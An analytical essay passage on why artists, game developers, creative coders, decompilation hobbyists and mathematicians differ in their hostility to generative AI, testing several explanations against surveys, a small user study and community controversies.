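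Some studies may find no preference for human art because of how they measure it. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found a preference when people had to choose between two works, but not reliably when they rated single works. Buyers usually choose between options, so rating experiments could understate the advantage of human work in a shop.

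When pictures are unlabelled, people often choose AI ones without knowing it. In autumn 2024 a popular blog posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers to guess which ones people had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed answers from 11,123 people. The median participant got 60 per cent right, little better than guessing. Participants thought a human had made their favourite picture 77 per cent of the time, while other participants thought a human had made those same pictures only 55 per cent of the time.

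Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of favourites were AI-generated. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of people chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. Participants named their favourite after guessing which pictures were AI-generated, so some may have chosen only from those they thought were made by people. But many people who object to AI art evidently object to how it was made rather than how it looks, and they can act on that objection only if somebody tells them that a picture is AI-generated.

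### Refunds, bans and the code nobody sees

When buyers learn that a product contains AI art, sellers can face strong pressure. *The AI art discourse and programming* describes a shirt for the video game *Terraria* that turned out to include AI art. The company withdrew the shirt and refunded all buyers, and its merchandise partner banned AI in artists' contracts. Staff had checked the design before release and noticed nothing wrong. The essay expresses puzzlement that a picture good enough to sell could become unacceptable because of how it was made.

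Several organisations have adopted rules on generative AI. Since January 2024 the game shop Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content, and it shows the disclosures to customers. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew its game of the year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because the studio had used generative AI during development. In January 2026 San Diego Comic-Con banned AI art from its art show, and the music shop Bandcamp banned music generated wholly or largely by AI.

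Steam's rules also show how differently people treat code and art. In January 2026 its owner, Valve, clarified that it was asking developers to disclose AI-generated content that players would see or hear, not their use of AI tools that merely make them more efficient. A studio whose programmers use coding agents all day therefore has much less to disclose than one that generates a single background poster.

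Software users have little reason to demand handwritten code. They never see it, and hardly anyone could name a person who wrote their banking app, so learning that AI wrote it doesn't spoil a connection with an author. They care whether the app works and keeps their money safe. Better testing can reassure users who worry about generated code, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a drawing made by a person. An experiment could test whether users care who wrote the code by giving people the same budgeting app and telling half of them that AI had written it.

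People who read code sometimes care a great deal about who wrote it. Godot's maintainers, for instance, wanted their feedback to train future colleagues. Like an art lover, a maintainer may want to know that a person made the work.

### Artists who keep quiet about AI

An artist can lose work for using AI, or just for being suspected of it. If audiences react to collaboration with AI as harshly as Raj's readers did, an artist who generated one background is safer saying nothing than explaining that the rest is handmade.

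In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that its AI had conducted with 1,250 workers, 125 of them in creative jobs. Ninety-seven per cent of the creative workers said AI saved them time, but 70 per cent talked about managing other people's judgement of their AI use. In the general sample of workers, 69 per cent also mentioned the stigma of using AI. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from the impression that only stigma holds artists back. People willing to be interviewed by an AI are also unlikely to be its fiercest opponents.

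Concealment can distort surveys badly. If a share *u* of artists use AI and a share *h* of those users deny it, a survey will find

*u* × (1 − *h*)

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 15 per cent of artists reported using generative AI at work. If half of the users denied using it, the true figure was 30 per cent. The denials could also have made opinions look more hostile, since someone hiding their use has a reason to sound disapproving. But people can sincerely dislike a tool they use under pressure, so concealed use doesn't mean the dislike was false.

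Social pressure can also lead people to overreport their use of AI. A Chinese painter whose clients expected AI sketches in 2024 had little reason to hide using it, and might even have exaggerated. Programmers face similar pressure from employers, so part of the gap in reported use between artists and programmers may reflect what each group can safely admit.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many artists have used generative AI in paid work without any artist having to admit it. They give half of the artists four harmless statements, such as "I own a graphics tablet", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I have used generative AI in paid work". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.4, about 30 per cent of the artists have used AI in paid work.

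## Cases that tell the explanations apart

An illustrator and a salaried software engineer differ in nearly every way that might matter. Machines can test more of the engineer's work, mistakes in it usually do more harm, and clients are less able to do it themselves. The engineer is also less likely to lose a commission, to feel robbed by AI training, or to care about having made the thing by hand. Comparing only these two can't show which difference causes the hostility. Some other groups resemble engineers in some ways and illustrators in others, so the six explanations make different predictions about them.

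People can easily adjust a prediction to fit a result they already know. This is easiest with the explanation based on what work means to people, because one can always claim that an angry group must have loved its craft. That explanation is more credible where people gave that reason themselves.

### Game programmers and the artists they work with

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) asks artists and programmers in one industry the same question. For its *2026 State of the Game Industry* report, GDC surveyed more than 2,300 people between 4 November and 5 December 2025, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views*.

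Four explanations predict that game programmers will be clearly less negative about generative AI than game artists, each for a different reason: a computer can test game code, a crash does more harm than an ugly texture, making a working game still requires an engineer, and the loudest complaints about training data come from artists. The explanation based on lost paid work predicts a smaller gap, because many people in both groups work for the same studios. The explanation based on the meaning of the work also predicts a smaller gap if programmers regard the game as their creation too.

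The survey question was "What impact do you think Generative AI is having on the game industry?" Sixty-four per cent of visual and technical artists thought the impact was negative, as did 63 per cent of designers and writers and 59 per cent of programmers. Among all respondents, 52 per cent thought it was negative, 30 per cent mixed and 7 per cent positive.

GDC gives a margin of error of 3 points for the whole survey, but no sample size for each profession. Programmers were 17 per cent of respondents and artists 16 per cent, which is roughly 390 and 370 people. If these were random samples and everyone answered the question, each group's figure would have a margin of about 5 points. The margin for the difference between them would be

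1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 370 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 390)

or about 7 points. The 5-point difference could therefore be chance, though a true gap of 12 points is also possible.

Artists, programmers and designers differed much more from the rest of the industry. They were 55 per cent of respondents, and about 62 per cent of them were negative. Since 52 per cent of all respondents were negative, the figure for everyone else must have been only about 40 per cent.

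Game programmers may still like coding tools, since someone could use a coding agent every day and think that generated art was ruining games. Stack Overflow asked programmers about tools in their own work, so its 22 per cent unfavourable isn't comparable with GDC's 59 per cent. Creative Boom asked about AI's effect on the respondent's industry, which is closer to GDC's question, and only 28 per cent of its creative professionals called the effect negative. If game programmers are twice as likely as designers and illustrators to call AI's effect negative, their industry probably influences their opinion more than whether they produce code or pictures.

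Layoffs might explain why some professions are more hostile to AI than others. Twenty-eight per cent of GDC's respondents had lost a job in the previous two years, and almost half of those hadn't found another. Designers had suffered the most layoffs in the past year (20 per cent) and were among the most negative about AI. People in business operations had suffered the fewest (8 per cent) and were among the most positive, but they also do very different work. Only 6 per cent of those affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as the reason. A better test would compare the opinions of people who had lost their jobs with those of people in the same profession who hadn't, but GDC didn't publish that comparison.

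Programmers may also have adopted the views of artists who are their colleagues and friends. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." When GDC asked what guided people's decisions about AI, more than 1,600 wrote an answer, and about 30 per cent of them opposed using it for anything. The main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and the risk to jobs. GDC used its own AI tool to sort the answers, so these results are approximate.

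Players' hostility could have the same effect. Players buy the whole game, so if a shop or awards body penalises a game for its generated art, the programmers suffer too, even though nobody minds how they wrote the code. One designer said, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash", but the backlash could be from players or from colleagues.

We can't tell from the survey which of these three causes matters most. But game programmers, who have the advantages that supposedly reconcile other programmers to AI, were almost as gloomy as artists about its effect on their industry. Being able to check AI's output, doing work where mistakes have serious consequences, and having scarce skills may lead programmers to like a tool without approving of its effect on the people around them.

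Opinion also probably worsened among GDC's respondents, though by an uncertain amount. The negative share rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, but GDC warns that changes to the 2026 survey make comparisons between years difficult, and that reliable ones will have to wait until 2027. It had revised its questions and brought in more marketers, investors and support staff. These added respondents probably made the 2026 result less negative, since business people were more positive than developers. But the share answering "mixed" fell from 51 to 30 per cent between 2025 and 2026, almost exactly matching the rise in negative answers, and a small change in the questionnaire could move people between those two replies.

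### Artists who work in code

Creative coders write code, as software engineers do, but to make art. For example, one might write a program that draws a different pattern every time it runs.

Some artists write programs that generate pictures. A computer can check that such a program runs but not that the picture is any good, so the explanation based on easy checking predicts a mixed reaction. Mistakes do little harm and may even improve the picture, so the need to avoid them doesn't protect these artists. Their programming skill should help them direct an AI agent, at least until anyone can do it. They could lose sales to people who use AI to generate similar work. They should be less aggrieved about AI training on their code without consent than about it training on their pictures, because many keep their best code private, but image generators can still train on the pictures it produces.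 If they value making the work themselves, they would probably object to having AI do it.

In *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?*, McCormack and Krol, two researchers at Monash University in Melbourne, set out what artists who write code might gain and lose. The paper is a short argument, so it can't show how common their view is. They expect experienced creative coders to benefit at first, because an AI agent can do in minutes what used to take days or weeks. An artist can try out an idea in Processing, a simplified programming environment, then have the agent translate it into a faster language. Agents could also revive old artworks written for computers that no longer exist.

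McCormack and Krol expect programming skill to lose its value in the longer term, once anyone can produce software. Their deeper objection is that writing the code is how the artist finds out what to make. They compare code to a potter's clay. An artist rarely carries out a finished idea, because the way the program behaves suggests what to do next. Someone who only describes the result to an agent misses these discoveries. McCormack and Krol think that directing agents may become a worthwhile art, but that it won't be creative coding.

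The paper is somewhat inconsistent about what audiences value. It defines creative coding as art appreciated for what the code produces, but later says that agents conflict with a tradition of treating the code itself as the aesthetic object. If audiences see only the pattern, the loss from using an agent falls mostly on the artist. The artist may also find surprises in the agent's output and build on them.

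Still, McCormack and Krol, who both work with code, have made almost the same objection as many illustrators. This suggests that programmers' attitudes depend partly on why they write code, not only on how easily a machine can test it. But McCormack and Krol also fear that their skills will become worthless, so their case can't show how much of the objection comes from love of the craft and how much from fear of being replaced.

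### Character artists who judged two tools

When the same people compare two tools, their age, income and profession can't explain why they prefer one to the other. For *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 14 artists who invent and draw characters, mostly as a personal project. Before trying the researchers' chatbot, which spoke as their character, the artists rated their attitudes to AI tools from 1 to 5.

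| | Average attitude | Standard deviation | Range | Average familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat systems, such as ChatGPT | 4.07 | 0.61 | 3 to 5 | 2.43 |
| Image generators, such as Midjourney | 3.07 | 1.41 | 1 to 5 | 2.64 |

The explanation based on ease of checking predicts no preference, because an artist can judge a line of dialogue or a drawing at a glance, and no automatic test exists for either. The explanation based on the harm mistakes cause also predicts none, since a bad suggestion for a character's childhood harms nobody. The other four predict that artists will prefer the chat system, because it doesn't imitate the skill these artists spent years learning, replace a drawing someone might pay for, train on their pictures or do the drawing for them.

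The artists did prefer chat systems, by one point, but with 14 people that estimate is very rough. If the two ratings were unrelated, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the preference, because the artists were slightly more familiar with image generators.

Their comments help a little to choose between the four remaining explanations. One artist objected that image generators are trained on pictures without permission and often reproduce their creators' styles, which could discourage those creators. Another refused to reconsider until questions of authorship were settled. A third had been falsely accused of using AI. Some were relaxed about generated text because it didn't affect their passion for making art. These comments are more about consent, authorship and enjoyment than lost commissions, as one might expect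 from people working on personal projects.

Consent alone can't easily explain the preference, since AI companies also trained chat systems on other people's writing without asking. The artists may object more strongly when companies train on work like their own, or they may be happy to let a machine do work they don't consider their art. Seven of them later made new pictures inspired by their conversations with the chatbot.

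These artists were much friendlier to AI than those in Jiang and colleagues' survey. Their average attitude to image generators was neutral, and only five of the 14 were negative. People who hate all AI are unlikely to volunteer to test a chatbot, so the study is better evidence about the difference between the two tools than about how artists in general see either one.

### Hobbyists who rebuild old games

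Game publishers normally sell games as machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Some hobbyists decompile games, meaning they reconstruct readable source code from the machine code, so they can study the games, modify them or make them run on other machines. In matching decompilation, the new source code has to compile into the game's original machine code. A computer can compare the two versions and report how much of the game matches, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

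If people welcomed AI because they could check its work, these hobbyists should have welcomed it too. They had no paid work to lose, and they published their code for others to reuse, so lost commissions and lack of consent also give them little reason to object. The other explanations predict that they would object, since players will tolerate a faulty version of an old game, AI has made a rare skill common, and many volunteers did the work because they enjoyed solving the puzzle.

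Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes the site where many people who decompile video games followed each other's progress. It opened in 2024 and showed a progress bar for each project. Its founder, who uses the name Encounter, announced its closure on 15 October 2026. Encounter wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several people years, and that the latest models had sped it up enormously (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

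Yet Encounter, the founder, approved of careful AI use with human guidance and review, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Encounter objected to people who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed almost nothing in return. Others raced to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions while volunteers were still working on the source code. Encounter also said people were calling these versions decompilations without understanding how the code worked, although understanding the games had been a main purpose of the hobby.

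The automatic check probably made this worse, because it measures how much of the code matches, and an agent can raise that number without anyone learning about the game. Watching the number rise had been fun when each fraction of a per cent took effort, but Encounter thought it had become "a hollow numbers game".

The founder's complaint fits the idea that people value the activity and the company of others who do it. It also resembles open-source maintainers' complaints about careless contributions, which can annoy even people who have no special love of handwritten code. The objection was close to the custom in fan communities that people may borrow freely but should give something back. It wasn't mainly about legal permission, since the projects were open source.

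Not every hobbyist shares Encounter's view. VGC describes the community as divided, with some members welcoming the speed, and the people who finish games with AI are hobbyists too. But an excellent automatic check clearly wasn't enough to satisfy everyone. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reported in November that some decompilation communities had given up altogether.

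### Mathematicians and the race to solve famous problems

Mathematicians can have an even better check. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker accepts it only when every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof.

If people welcome AI when its work is easy to check, mathematicians should be enthusiastic. The seriousness of mistakes also predicts enthusiasm, because an error can undermine later work, so experts should remain in demand. The effect on the value of their skill could push them either way, since it takes an expert to interpret a long generated proof, but finding proofs was among the hardest parts of an expert's job. Mathematicians with permanent university posts have little paid work to lose immediately. They publish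 results for others to use but expect credit, so if consent matters, they should complain about missing citations. If they value understanding more than answers, they should welcome help with a proof but object to large numbers of results that nobody has understood.

Some already find the tools useful. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a fair number said that AI had helped their own research, though in limited ways. On 11 September, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argued that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms both the science and its community. They gave several reasons:

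- Solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the ground in which new ideas grow.
- Companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time for a proper write-up, for isolating new methods or for citing earlier work. This raises questions of attribution and plagiarism.
- AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and fit them into the subject. Without this work, mathematicians would no longer pass ideas on to one another.
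- Years of training have traditionally given people understanding and the ability to ask new questions, as well as an answer. A system that produces the answer directly no longer serves those other goals.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could improve genuine mathematical study. They think the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology. They don't mention pay or redundancies. They compare their position with that of "other scientific and creative professions".

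Mathematicians also have a practical reason to care about understanding. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the future work that a shortcut creates. A correct proof that nobody understands is rather like a program that passes its tests but that no engineer knows how to change.

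Terence Tao, one of the medallists, also worried that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has developed (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. Encounter's volunteers had a very similar experience when strangers used AI to finish their projects.

Mathematicians disagree about the declaration. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a rebuttal by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and he argues that a community can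 interpret an AI's proof as it does these. Nguyen works for a company competing to develop AI, but his argument is good. It assumes, however, that mathematicians will have the time and the will to interpret the proofs, which the medallists doubt.

Mathematicians may use AI because its output is easy to check, but that can't explain why they object to it. If anything, easy checking contributed to their objections, because a company can use proof checkers to establish that its system has solved a famous problem before anyone understands the solution. The medallists' reasons fit a concern for the purpose of the work and, to a lesser extent, for credit. They don't mention jobs, but they are among the most secure people in the profession, so their silence is weak evidence about what doctoral students fear.

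### The predictions side by side

Each cell gives the reaction we would expect if that explanation were the only one that mattered.

| Explanation | Game programmers, compared with artists | Creative coders | Character artists | Decompilation hobbyists | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checking | Much less negative | Mixed | No preference | Favourable | Favourable |
| Cost of mistakes | Less negative | Hostile | No preference | Hostile | Favourable |
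| Skill needed | Much less negative | Favourable at first, then hostile | Prefer chat | Hostile | Unclear |
| Lost paid work | About as negative | Hostile | Prefer chat | Little objection | Little objection from those with secure posts |
| Consent and credit | Less negative | More hostile to image generators than to coding agents | Prefer chat | Little objection | Complaints about credit |
| Meaning of the work | About as negative, if they see the game as their creation | Hostile | Prefer chat | Hostile | Hostile to answers without understanding |
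| **What happened** | 59% negative, against 64% of artists | Two researchers expected early gains and a later loss | Chat 4.07, image generators 3.07 | Founder closed the site over careless use, while hobbyists were divided | Some found AI useful, but leading mathematicians opposed the companies' race |

The easy-checking explanation fits these cases worst, although it might still explain why some of these people use AI. The explanation based on the meaning of the work fits every column, but its prediction for game programmers depends on an assumption that GDC didn't test. The skill explanation also fits well outside the game studios, and it is hard to separate from meaning because people often love what they are good at.

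Photo retouchers would help separate the two explanations. Removing a stray lamp-post from a wedding picture took skill that people paid for, but probably gave few retouchers much joy. If retouchers resent AI as much as illustrators do, the loss of a valuable skill is probably enough to cause hostility. If they mind it much less, even when they have lost as much income, enjoyment of the work must matter too.
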